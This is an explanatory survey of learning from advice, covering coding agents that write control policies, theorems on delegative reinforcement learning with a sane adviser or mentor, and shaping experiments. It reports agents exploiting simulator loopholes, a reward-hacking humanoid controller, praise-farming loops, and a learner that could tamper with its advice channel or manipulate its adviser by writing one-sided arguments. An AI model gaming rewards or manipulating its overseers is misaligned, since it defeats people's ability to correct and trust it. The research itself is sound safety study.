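The written policies beat standard reinforcement learning on 15 of the 16 tasks, usually after far less practice. DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment, was a stronger baseline. It reached the target on the locked-door grid after 400,000 steps, over 200 times as many as Codex needed, but it scored higher than the written policies on both walking tasks. The written policy for the walker also needed only slightly less practice. The zeros in the table are partly due to limited training, since the StarCraft learners had only about two million steps.

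Reading the source code made a modest difference when the agent could practise, raising the average score on eight tasks, lowering it on three and leaving five unchanged. It mattered much more when the agent had only recordings to work from. With one set of recordings from a simulated kitchen, policies written with the source code completed all four chores in 92% of trials, compared with 3% for policies written without it. On six tasks that involved following instructions on a grid, Codex read the code and wrote policies that succeeded every time, without seeing a demonstration or making an attempt.

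Codex's written policies did worse than learned ones at precise movement. Codex had recordings and source code but no practice, and its policies averaged 59.9 on nine datasets of running, hopping and walking. CQL, a reinforcement learning method designed for recorded data, averaged 80.6. On a simulated hand, the written policies averaged 17.4, while networks that copied the recorded actions averaged 34.8. Copying also scored higher on all three sets of recordings that came from people. This fits Polanyi's point about skills like cycling, because the demonstrations contained useful knowledge that the agent could not turn into rules, even with a full description of the physics.

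### Other tests of written policies

In ControlHarbor, some agents chose to write the structure of a controller and use a search to set its numbers. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for simulated robots. A language model proposes quantities that might matter, such as the body's tilt or a repeating timing signal, and random search finds how strongly each should affect each motor.

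For Atari games, the model wrote the whole policy. In one game of Pong, the policy steered the paddle towards the ball's current position, so the paddle arrived late. The model changed the target to the ball's predicted position five steps ahead and made the paddle respond to smaller gaps. The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next game. However, 72% of the 360 Atari games scored below the same run's previous best. The method therefore keeps the best version, which it can identify only from the score.

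The score can also reward the wrong behaviour, as Mania and colleagues had found. Ahmed and colleagues report a humanoid controller that typically finished 0.44 metres behind its starting position but still earned 473 points, because the reward function gives points for staying upright.

Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, tested controllers written by coding agents on fluid-control problems, such as operating jets to reduce the drag on a cylinder. The agents and reinforcement learning were allowed the same number of simulation steps. The best written controller scored higher than the best trained policy on eight of 13 problems, equalled it on two and scored lower on three. On average, the researchers spent about $12 per problem on the agent they used most.

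One controller, for a thin film of falling liquid, waits 11 steps before reacting to a wave, about as long as the wave takes to travel from the sensor to the jet. Nobody had suggested this delay to the agent. Garnier and colleagues had to prohibit agents from altering the simulator, copying it to look ahead, or reading its hidden variables. They warn that without such rules an agent may exploit loopholes and never find a legitimate way to control the flow.

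In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 28 simulated robot manipulation tasks, such as retrieving an object from behind obstacles, with a budget of $20 per program. Specialists had built planners for 16 of these tasks, and those planners succeeded 47% of the time. Programs by three agents had average success rates between 56% and 95%. The agents still had difficulty sweeping and pouring many small objects. On one sweeping task, the best agent succeeded in 3% of trials, and in 44% when it could read the source code.

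People can also supply part of a policy in ordinary language. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on hints. Human players often agree beforehand on what each hint will mean. Without such an agreement, the best policy written by a coding agent averaged 14.87 points out of 25 when it played with a bot that follows one set of human conventions. When the same agent was given a written description of those conventions, its policies averaged 20.25. The bot averages 21.05 when it plays with a copy of itself.

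Neural networks trained by playing with copies of themselves scored over 24 with those copies, more than any written policy, but only 4 to 6 with the bot. Chirra and colleagues then trained a network in the same way while penalising it for departing from a written policy's choices. It averaged 24.28 with its copy and 21.97 with the bot, in both cases outscoring the written policy that had guided it. The human advice started as a document and reached the network as a program that could choose an action in every situation. The partner was still a bot, and Chirra and colleagues caution against treating the result as evidence about working with people.

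### What the agents were given

For tasks that have a simulator and a score, an agent can often write a policy in an hour or for $20 of model usage, whereas the first version of R1 took three person-months. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the experiments weaken two of the older arguments against writing policies directly. Exceptions are less of an obstacle when an agent can play thousands of games and inspect the failures. An agent that runs its own policy also sees the unfamiliar situations that the policy's mistakes lead to, unlike an author working only on paper.

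The agents started with knowledge their models had learned from published work. In 199 ControlHarbor sessions on walking robots, every controller belonged to a known family of designs. Wei and colleagues added a soft, air-driven arm to test agents on a less common system. The agents passed all 27 sessions, using the standard approach from research on soft robots. Merler and colleagues offer some contrary evidence, since their agents used manoeuvres that, as far as the researchers know, had not appeared in earlier work on the same tasks.

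Relying on published designs doesn't make a controller worse, but it limits what these results show about fields where the knowledge is unpublished. To write R1's rules, for example, a coding agent would have had to question DEC's staff or learn from a simulator that could tell good configurations from bad ones. Somebody would first have had to build that simulator using the same knowledge.

Coding agents can practise on real robots as well as in simulators. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a paper on testing agents that control robots, describes a system called ENPIRE that lets coding agents reset a real scene, run a policy, check the outcome and try again. The agents used it to train policies that succeed 99% of the time on dexterous tasks such as organising a box of pins. In these tasks, though, a failed attempt does little harm and a machine can recognise success.

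The experiments leave out tasks that lack those properties. If the agent had only one robot, a real staircase and no simulator, it could not replay the fall and correct its code. A score would not have revealed R1's mistake with incomplete orders unless its designer had foreseen the problem. For these tasks, a person still has to say what to do or what went wrong.

### Maintenance cost or lack of strength

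Weng also suggests that hand-written rules lost favour because they were too hard to maintain, even though many were strong enough. Each new rule risked breaking an old one, until nobody dared to delete anything. Coding agents would remove that difficulty, and old successes could become automatic tests that every later version has to pass.

R1's history partly supports this, because the system performed satisfactorily while becoming harder to change. One of Wei and colleagues' experiments does too. Agents had to make the humanoid walk at two higher speeds. When they started from an empty controller, they passed in 4 of 9 sessions at one speed and 2 of 10 at the other. When they started from a controller that another model had written for the next lower speed, they passed in 7 of 8 and 7 of 9. Some of the gain must come from the head start, but the agents could evidently improve unfamiliar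 code within an hour.

Adapting a policy to a changed task gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues let Codex revise a policy once, with access to the source code but without practice. When they changed how much of the grid the policy could see, most of the old policies failed almost completely, but the revised ones succeeded in at least 98% of trials. In StarCraft, a policy for eight units against nine won only 4% of battles when its units could see less far, and the revised version won 2%. Another revised policy, for 27 units against 30, won none.

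Unlike DEC with R1, none of these experiments kept a policy in use for years while the world around it changed. An agent could have edited R1's rules much faster than DEC's staff did, but somebody would still have had to tell it about each new product. Weng acknowledges that patches can pile up until even an agent cannot manage them.

Weng's explanation works best for cases like R1 and walking robots, where people had already written strong rules by hand. It works less well for Montezuma's Revenge and the simulated hand, where editing also took little effort but the written policies were still weak.

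## What can be proved about a learner that may ask an adviser

Theorists have worked out what a learner can achieve if it has only one attempt, as a physical robot near a staircase does, but can sometimes let an adviser decide.

Without an adviser's help, a learner can guarantee very little. Kosoy (2019) gives a small example in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can take action a or action b. In one world, a earns a reward of 1 on every step, while b traps the agent in a state where it never earns anything again. In another world, a is the trap and b earns the reward. The agent cannot tell which world it is in until it acts. If it starts with a with probability p, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, so over a million steps the agent's expected regret is at least about 500,000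 in one of the worlds, whatever algorithm it runs.

Most theorems about reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assumption. Some assume there are no traps, and others assume the agent returns to its starting point after every attempt. A third group compares the agent only with what it could still achieve from its current position, so a robot at the bottom of the stairs counts as doing well. Kosoy points out that algorithms built for such guarantees explore at random, and so eventually enter every trap they encounter.

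Somebody therefore has to give the learner knowledge about the world, either by writing it down formally or by supplying it while the learner is running. Kosoy prefers the second option because human knowledge is complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive.

### Delegation to a sane adviser

Kosoy's learner has one extra action besides its ordinary ones, delegation. When it delegates, the adviser picks an ordinary action, which has the same effect as if the learner had taken it. The learner sees that action and what happens next.

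The learner knows the reward function, so it knows which states are worth reaching, but it doesn't know where its actions lead. It starts with N hypotheses, one of which must be true, and considers them equally likely. Each hypothesis describes both how the world works and how the adviser behaves.

The adviser has to be "sane", which Kosoy defines by two conditions that must hold in every state:

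- The adviser never takes an action that loses long-run value, which means that it never enters a trap.
- The adviser takes some long-run optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

Here, long-run value means the best average reward the agent can still get as the discount factor γ approaches 1. An action is long-run optimal if it is the best choice for every γ close enough to 1.

This requires very little skill from the adviser. Suppose the delivery robot makes one delivery after another. An adviser who picks directions at random, but never the one that leads onto the staircase, is sane for any ε below one quarter, although it would take a very long time to deliver anything. But the adviser must never make an unsafe move. One who rolls onto the stairs once in a million moves, and otherwise steers perfectly, is not sane for any ε.

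The algorithm works as follows:

1. Every T rounds, the learner draws a hypothesis at random, using its current beliefs as the probabilities, and works out the best policy if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each move, it checks the action that this policy recommends. If the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list, the learner takes it.
3. If the adviser would never take the action under at least one of these hypotheses, the learner delegates.
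4. After each round, the learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and deletes any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.
5. If it deletes the hypothesis it drew in step 1, it spends the rest of the T rounds taking any action that passes the check in step 2, and delegates when there is none.

The check in step 2 works because a sane adviser never enters a trap, so any action the adviser might take is safe. The learner can therefore find out that an action is safe without trying it.

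In the two-worlds example, suppose the learner draws the hypothesis that a is safe. Under the other hypothesis, the adviser would never take a, so the learner delegates. The adviser takes a, which rules out the other hypothesis, and the learner can act alone from then on.

The adviser's behaviour is usually less informative. Suppose two hypotheses remain. Under the first, north is the best move, and the adviser makes it 5% of the time and otherwise waits. Under the second, north is a trap and the adviser always waits. A single move north by the adviser proves the first hypothesis, but each wait only multiplies its odds by 0.95. If the two start out equally likely and η is 0.01, the learner gives up on north after the adviser has waited 90 times. If north is in fact the best move, the chance of this happening is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%.

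Deleting hypotheses lets the learner take calculated risks. Otherwise, a single far-fetched hypothesis under which some action is a trap could make the learner delegate forever. But the learner may delete the true hypothesis by mistake, and then the check in step 2 no longer guarantees safety. Kosoy shows that the probability of this mistake is at most η(N − 1), so the learner avoids traps with high probability.

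The number of delegations is limited because the learner only delegates when it expects to learn something. With N hypotheses, its initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is ln N. Each delegation reduces this entropy by at least about ηε in expectation, so the expected number of delegations is at most about ln N / (ηε). With 100 hypotheses, an η of 0.001 and an ε of 0.1, the bound is about 46,000, up to a constant.

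### The two bounds in numbers

A learner with discount factor γ has an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, since rewards much further away hardly count. Kosoy scales regret so that it lies between 0 and 1, and proves that for suitable choices of η and T it is less than

C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4).

Here A is the number of actions, τ measures how bad a recoverable mistake can be, and C is a constant the paper does not specify. When the effective horizon grows from 10⁴ to 10⁸ steps, the last factor falls from 0.1 to 0.01, so the bound on regret shrinks tenfold.

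The other bound limits the probability that the learner delegates more than K times. It is the sum of two terms. One shrinks with the horizon in the same way as the regret bound. The other is proportional to

(1/K) · [1/(1 − γ)]^(1/4).

When the horizon grows from 10⁴ to 10⁸, K has to grow tenfold to keep this second term the same size. Since the number of steps grows 10,000-fold, the share of steps on which the learner delegates falls by a factor of 1,000.

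These rates are encouraging, but the bounds are very loose. With 100 hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1, C = 1 and τ = 0, the regret bound falls below 1 only when the effective horizon exceeds about 6 × 10¹³ steps. Scaled regret never exceeds 1, so the theorem gives no information for shorter horizons. A robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds, like the one MacGlashan and colleagues trained, would need about 67,000 years to take 6 × 10¹³ steps. The bound limits only the worst case, and the algorithm may do much better. The theorem's main contribution is to show that a learner in a world with traps can get close to the best possible reward with help on a vanishing share of its decisions.

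The proof also requires finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must choose the horizon before the learner starts.

### When only the adviser knows the reward

Kosoy had started with a harder version of the problem in the 2017 essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the learner doesn't see the reward either and has to infer it from the adviser's choices. A merely sane adviser is then not enough, because the one who moves at random but avoids the stairs shows the learner where the danger is but not where the parcels should go.

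The essay instead requires an adviser who takes better actions with higher probability. A parameter β measures how strongly the adviser favours them, much as in the model of Jeon and colleagues. For the learner's losses to vanish as the horizon t grows, β has to grow faster than t^(2/3), so a thousandfold increase in the horizon requires more than a hundredfold increase in β. The exponent comes from balancing two losses. Suppose the learner delegates whenever it expects to lose more than t^(−1/x)/β by acting alone, for some number x. Over t steps, it then loses up to about t^(1 − 1/x)/β through its own choices. It delegates at most about t^(2/x) times and loses about 1/β each time, because the adviser isn't perfect. The two totals grow at the same rate when x is 3, and both are then about t^(2/3)/β.

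An adviser of this kind always has some chance of choosing a trap. The chance falls exponentially as β times the loss grows, so it can be tiny when the loss would be large, but only if the adviser recognises the danger.

The essay also allows for "corrupt" states, in which someone has manipulated or replaced the adviser, or the learner has tampered with the channel that carries the advice. The learner can avoid these states if the adviser is extremely averse to them. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* requires an adviser who acts as if the learner would do as much harm as possible after corruption occurred, and acknowledges that this requirement is much too strong in general.

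In October 2017, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* let the learner see the reward, so the adviser only had to meet the weaker condition of sanity. The 2019 paper builds on this version.

### A pessimistic learner with a mentor

Kosoy's safety argument relies on knowing that the adviser never enters a trap. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) relies mainly on the learner's own caution. It calls the adviser a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe.

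The learner has a countable, possibly infinite, set of models of the world. It keeps the most probable ones, in order, until together they cover a fixed share, β, of the total probability. Here β sets the level of pessimism. The learner then chooses the policy whose worst-case value across the models it kept is highest.

For example, the delivery robot might notice a new shortcut. It gives 90% probability to a model in which the shortcut leads to the door and 8% to one in which the shortcut hides a staircase. If β is 0.95, the robot keeps both models, so the shortcut's worst-case value is zero and the robot takes the usual route. If β is 0.85, it keeps only the more probable model and takes the shortcut.

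A learner this cautious might never find out how to do better, so it needs the mentor. At each step it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate the reward the mentor would get. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the learner's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. These results do not by themselves rule out disaster, because they compare the two policies from whatever situation the learner has reached. If the learner has fallen down the stairs and cannot recover, every policy is equally good from there, so its policy still matches the mentor's.

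Protection against disaster comes from a separate theorem. Take any event E that has never happened. If a program with limited time and memory can recognise E, the probability that the learner never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w).

Here w is the learner's initial belief in the true model. The proof uses a second model that is identical to the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Both models make the same predictions until E happens, so until then the learner's belief in the second model stays at a fixed fraction c of its belief in the true one. If β is high enough, the learner keeps the second model in its set. With that model in the set, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the learner either does something else or asks the mentor.

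Nobody has to tell the learner what E is. A robot that has never fallen down the stairs will probably not do so on its own, even if its designers forgot that the building has stairs. The argument also applies to events people welcome, such as finding a faster route, so the learner tends to leave these to the mentor too.

The learner may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a β of 0.95 gives no guarantee, and a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while at the start, which would raise the learner's belief in the true model.

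The learner can also do better than its mentor. In one example, a mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. The learner ends up choosing heads more than half the time. But the results describe only what happens eventually, so they set no limit on how long this takes, and the calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of models.

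### When asking cannot work

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask what a learner can do without a list of possible worlds. In each round the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor with a fixed policy. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, but the learner never observes these probabilities. Their product is the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds, and the learner's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own.

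They first show that, in the worst case, a learner that asks on a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

A numerical example illustrates the proof. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and divide this range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help identify the safe action in other sections. The wrong action has a risk of 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section, falling to zero at the edges. A learner that acts a million times and asks 1,000 questions can know the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest, and guesses wrong about 450,000 times at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of surviving is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

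The mentor in this example follows a policy with 10,000 unrelated parts, so each answer helps with only one. In the proof, as T grows, the number of parts grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of rounds.

### When the learner can generalise

Plaut and colleagues' positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension. With two actions, this is the size of the largest set of situations for which every combination of actions is produced by some policy in the class. For example, one class contains the rules "go north if the staircase is less than c metres away, otherwise go east", with one rule for each value of c. Any single distance can lead to either action, depending on c. With two different distances, no rule gives "east" for the shorter and "north" for the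 longer, so the VC dimension is 1.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not too concentrated on a few points. If an opponent may choose the situations freely, the theorem requires a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, to be finite. If the Littlestone dimension is d, a suitable learner that hears the right answer every time makes at most d mistakes on average.

The learner also needs some way to tell when its experience applies. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization". Let μ(x, y) be the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in situation x, and let π(x) be the mentor's action there. For any two situations x and x′,

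|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. In other words, using the mentor's answer from a similar situation costs little.

Their algorithm uses both assumptions. It assigns a weight to each of a finite set of policies that approximate the class. Occasionally it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of the policies that disagree with the answer. In each round it draws a policy by weight and finds the most similar situation in which the mentor took the action that policy recommends. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. The weights limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. As T grows, the total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds with questions both fall to zero.

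Local generalization fails where a small change makes a large difference, as at the top of a staircase. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, discuss a similar case in which the cancer risk of a spot on an X-ray jumps at a size of 3 mm. They answer that a good description of the situation would place 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The learner must measure distances correctly, but it doesn't need the description itself. They compare this ability to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem.

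### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A robot that never moves avoids the stairs but delivers nothing. The 2024 paper left open whether a learner could also earn a high reward in a world with traps and no resets. The 2025 paper proves that it can, even with infinitely many states. The gap between the mentor's total reward and the learner's grows more slowly than T, as does the number of questions the learner asks.

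The proof splits the shortfall into two parts. Suppose the mentor and the learner each drive a robot from the same starting point. The learner may act worse than the mentor would in the places it reaches, and similarity limits this part, as before. The learner may also end up in worse places than the mentor. To limit this part, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's actions in similar states lead to similar next states.

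The earlier guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, because the learner never observes the probabilities of catastrophe and so its behaviour can't depend on them. The proof can therefore use a definition that covers drifting away from the states the mentor would visit. With that definition, the total shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times the earlier bound on catastrophe.

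The number of questions the learner asks depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over T rounds, the share in which the learner asks falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n + 2)). The table shows how many rounds it takes for this share to fall to 1%, ignoring constants.

| Dimensions | Rounds until the learner asks 1% of the time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10¹² |
| 3 | 10¹⁶ |
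| 10 | 10⁴⁴ |

The robot's position on the floor has only two dimensions, but a camera image has thousands. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole space.

### What each theorem assumes of the adviser

| Work | What the adviser must be like | Can the learner surpass the adviser? |
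|---|---|---|
| *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Knows the world and the reward; favours better actions ever more strongly as the horizon grows; strongly avoids corruption | Yes, it approaches the best possible reward |
| Kosoy (2019) | Never enters a trap; takes a long-run optimal action with probability above ε | Yes, it approaches the best possible reward |
| Cohen and Hutter (2020) | Follows some policy in a countable set; avoids the disaster in question | Sometimes, but the theorem only guarantees that it matches the mentor |
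| Plaut and colleagues (2024) | Follows one fixed policy from a learnable class; local generalization holds | No guarantee beyond matching the mentor's safety |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | As in 2024, with similar states also leading to similar next states | No guarantee beyond matching the mentor's reward |

The entries in the last column differ mainly because of what each learner knows about the reward. Kosoy's learner knows the reward function, so it can recognise the best of the adviser's safe actions even if the adviser rarely takes it. The learners of Plaut and colleagues receive no reward signal, so they can only imitate the adviser.

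All five results allow the learner to ask in any situation it reaches, and all require the adviser to be consistent in some sense. In the two papers by Plaut and colleagues, the mentor must always give the same answer in the same situation, which rules out someone who passes the staircase sometimes to the north and sometimes to the south. Kosoy's adviser may choose at random, and so may Cohen and Hutter's mentor, whose policy may also change with experience.

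The assumptions about safety matter most when the learner asks often. If a human adviser makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 delegations, a learner that delegates 46,000 times, as in the calculation above, has a 99% chance of at least one fatal mistake. With 100 delegations, the chance is 1%. Delegating less often therefore reduces the risk from the adviser's errors as well as saving time. Experiments with people are needed to measure how often real advisers make such mistakes.

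### Whether such an adviser exists

Critics of delegative reinforcement learning have asked why anyone should expect to find an adviser who avoids every catastrophe. Kosoy reasonably answers that if a person can accomplish a task, somebody already has the necessary knowledge. Plaut and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and a backup driver in an autonomous car. In their 2024 paper, they add that if no sufficiently safe adviser exists for an application, it may be better to avoid that application.

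This answer doesn't extend to dangers that people cannot handle themselves. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* describes its conditions as "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". It also says the conditions make the theory unsuitable for an AI meant to prevent catastrophes, because the adviser would already have to be able to avoid those catastrophes. Kosoy has also worked on versions that allow the adviser a small probability of causing lasting harm.

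Some such assumption is unavoidable, however. If the same action is a trap in one world and necessary in another, and neither the learner nor the adviser can tell which world they are in, nobody can guarantee a good result. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore includes a weaker theorem for an adviser who has only beliefs about the world. If the learner is right to treat those beliefs as well calibrated, it comes to act as well as possible, judged by those beliefs. It may still fall into a trap that the adviser didn't know about.

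A harder objection is that an adviser who is safe alone may not be safe when working with the learner. Suppose the learner is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and delegates to someone who doesn't know how reactors work. Left alone, this person would never have started building one, but now has to choose the next step. The theorem requires the adviser to be sane in every state, including states that only the learner's plans could bring about.

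Kosoy's proposed solution is for the adviser to keep a diary, writing down the reasoning behind any complicated plan before acting on it. The diary is part of the world that the learner observes and acts on. A sensible adviser would not build a reactor without first reading or writing an explanation of how it works. The learner takes only actions that the adviser might take, so before building a reactor it would have to write an explanation that the adviser could have written and would find convincing.

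The same reasoning is meant to cover a learner that builds a harmless-looking gadget which later copies itself out of control. If the adviser avoids building machines they don't understand, the learner has no grounds for treating such a step as safe. This doesn't require the adviser to inspect the learner's plan and object to it. Cohen and Hutter make a similar distinction, warning that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one too complex for the mentor to carry out by accident.

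The diary is an informal proposal that no theorem covers yet. Kosoy acknowledges that it would not be enough to prevent manipulation, because the learner could write down only the arguments for a plan. One remedy under consideration is a form of debate in which the adviser would hear both sides.

Critics have also argued that the hardest part is giving the learner the right initial hypotheses. Kosoy replies that a highly capable learner would need a rich set of hypotheses anyway, including some about how people behave, so modelling the adviser adds little difficulty. The critics worry that many more hypotheses may lead to capable behaviour than to behaviour that is both capable and safe. The theorems do not settle this disagreement, because Kosoy, like Cohen and Hutter, assumes that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, and Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner knows the class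 containing the mentor's policy.

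## Experiments with programmed advisers

The theorems require advisers with particular properties. To test what happens when an adviser lacks them, researchers often replace the person with a script, a controller or a trained agent. They can make this adviser give wrong answers exactly one time in five, for example, or stay silent nine times in ten, and they can repeat the training as often as they like. In one study below, most of the learning curves average 500 runs of 300 games each, or 150,000 games per curve, which is more than any person would label. Such experiments measure how errors of a known kind and rate affect a learner, but they can't show whether people make errors of that kind.

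### Rules built into a neural network

Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, built a learner much like the Advice Taker that McCarthy had proposed. An observer watches the learner and, at any point during training, can make an occasional suggestion in a small programming language. Lecture slides from Kansas State University (2000) give examples from a video game. One rule tells the agent to move east and then north if an enemy is nearby to the west and an obstacle is nearby to the north. Another tells a surrounded agent to keep pushing and moving east until it no longer can. Somebody has to define terms such as "surrounded" for the program beforehand.

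The learner uses a form of Q-learning in which a neural network replaces the table of action values. The program turns each rule into new units in this network. For example, if a rule has two conditions, each might send a signal of 4 to a new unit that switches on only when the total exceeds 6, which requires both conditions to hold. The unit then raises the value of the recommended action.

From then on, Q-learning adjusts the rule's weights like any others in the network. If moving east in that situation keeps leading to bad results, the rule gradually loses its influence. Unlike R1's rules, these don't have to cover every situation, because the network has a value for every action even where no rule applies.

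Maclin and Shavlik found that good advice significantly increased the learner's reward, no matter what stage of training it had reached. Further advice increased the reward again, and the method worked better than a simpler way of using advice. These gains depended on good advice. A learner can unlearn a bad rule only by experiencing its consequences.

### Advice as extra reward

Potential-based shaping, described earlier, gives each state a score and rewards the learner for changes in the score. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended it to advice about actions in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). The adviser gives each action a in each state s a score Φ(s, a), which is high for recommended actions. After a move from s to s′, the learner receives an additional reward of

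γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is its next action. Over a whole route, each score is added once and subtracted once, apart from the first, which is only subtracted. The learned value of every action is therefore too low by exactly Φ(s, a). To correct for this, the learner has to choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). If it does so and the scores stay fixed, the advice leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even if the advice is wrong.

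Suppose the delivery robot is in the square west of the staircase, and its adviser gives north a score of 1 and every other move a score of 0. All the learned values start at zero, so the robot first tries north. With experience, the learned value of north settles at 0.66 − 1 = −0.34, and that of south at 0.66. Adding the adviser's score back makes the two values equal, as they should be. Without this step, the robot would avoid north, the move its adviser recommended.

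The guarantee applies to the policy the learner ends up with. If the adviser gives the score of 1 to east instead, the robot rolls down the stairs on its first visit and learns nothing more.

Suitable scores are hard to choose, and a person who says "good" or "bad" isn't supplying scores of this kind. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a solution in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015). The learner trains a second table of values, with the negative of the person's signal as the reward, and uses that table as Φ. Once the table has settled, the extra reward on each move equals the person's original signal. The researchers argued that the optimal policy still doesn't change, and that the learner has nothing to add back because Φ starts at zero.

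This argument was mistaken, as Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, explained in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). The learned values are too low by the current Φ, which is no longer zero. If the additional reward equals the person's signal, the learner maximises the sum of the two rewards, and the best policy for that sum can differ from the best policy for the original reward. For example, the robot that earned praise for every step towards the door would again do best by stepping back and forward forever. Behboudian and colleagues instead leave the reward unchanged and use the advice only to influence which action the learner picks. This influence fades to zero over time.

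### Labels multiplied into the policy

In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced Advise, the method mentioned earlier that treats "right" and "wrong" as labels on actions. Let C be the adviser's consistency, meaning the probability that a label is correct. Let d be the number of "right" labels for an action in a given state, minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is optimal is then

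C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d).

With C = 0.8 and d = 2, this is 0.94, which matches the odds of 16 to 1 in the earlier example.

This formula applies to each action separately. For the policy, Griffith and colleagues assume that the adviser considers exactly one action best in each state, so praise for one action counts against the others. The weight of action a becomes C^d · (1 − C)^D, where d is the count for a and D is the sum of the counts for all the other actions. If north has two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones and the robot's other three moves have no labels, north has a weight of 0.64 and the others 0.04 each. North's share of the total is 84%, less than the 94% from the single-action formula, because the total includes three other moves.

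The learner also has its own policy, based on the rewards it has received. It uses Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single estimate. The learner estimates the probability that each action is best by repeatedly drawing values from these ranges and counting how often each action has the highest value. Advise multiplies this probability by the one from the labels, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

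Suppose the robot's experience gives south a probability of 70% and the other moves 10% each. After the multiplication, north has 64% and south 28%. If experience had made the robot 99% sure of south, the same two labels would leave south with 94%. The advice therefore has less influence as the learner becomes surer from its own experience, and the designer doesn't have to plan when to phase it out.

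Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated adviser. They compared it with three methods that turn each label into a number. Action biasing adds this number to an action's value when the learner chooses what to do, control sharing sometimes switches to the most praised action, and reward shaping adds the number to the reward. The table shows how much each method improved the total reward in Pac-Man, where zero means the method did no better than learning without feedback.

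| Simulated feedback | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every move, always correct | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| After 10% of moves, always correct | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| After 50% of moves, 80% correct | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| After every move, 55% correct | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |

Advise had the best average in six of the eight tests across the two games. When the labels were only slightly more accurate than chance, Advise gave them little weight, while the other methods did worse in Pac-Man than with no feedback. With reward shaping, Pac-Man sometimes moved back and forth between two squares until a ghost approached, like the robot that collects praise without delivering.

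The comparison favours Advise in one respect, because it was given the true value of C. The other methods have no setting for the error rate, and the researchers had tuned them only for perfect feedback. In a separate test, the true value of C was 0.8 but Advise was set to other values. Setting it to 0.55 made the feedback almost useless, while setting it to 1.0 sped up learning in both games. However, Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse final policy.

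They also had to adjust the games to fit the assumption that only one action is best. Where several actions were equally good, they added a penalty of 10 to all but one of them. The square west of the staircase would have needed this penalty too, since north and south are equally good there.

Griffith and colleagues also make the more important assumption that the adviser knows the right answer and random noise sometimes flips the label. Taking the majority of repeated labels then corrects mistakes. If each of five labels on the same move has an independent 80% chance of being correct, the majority is correct 94% of the time, and more labels raise that percentage.

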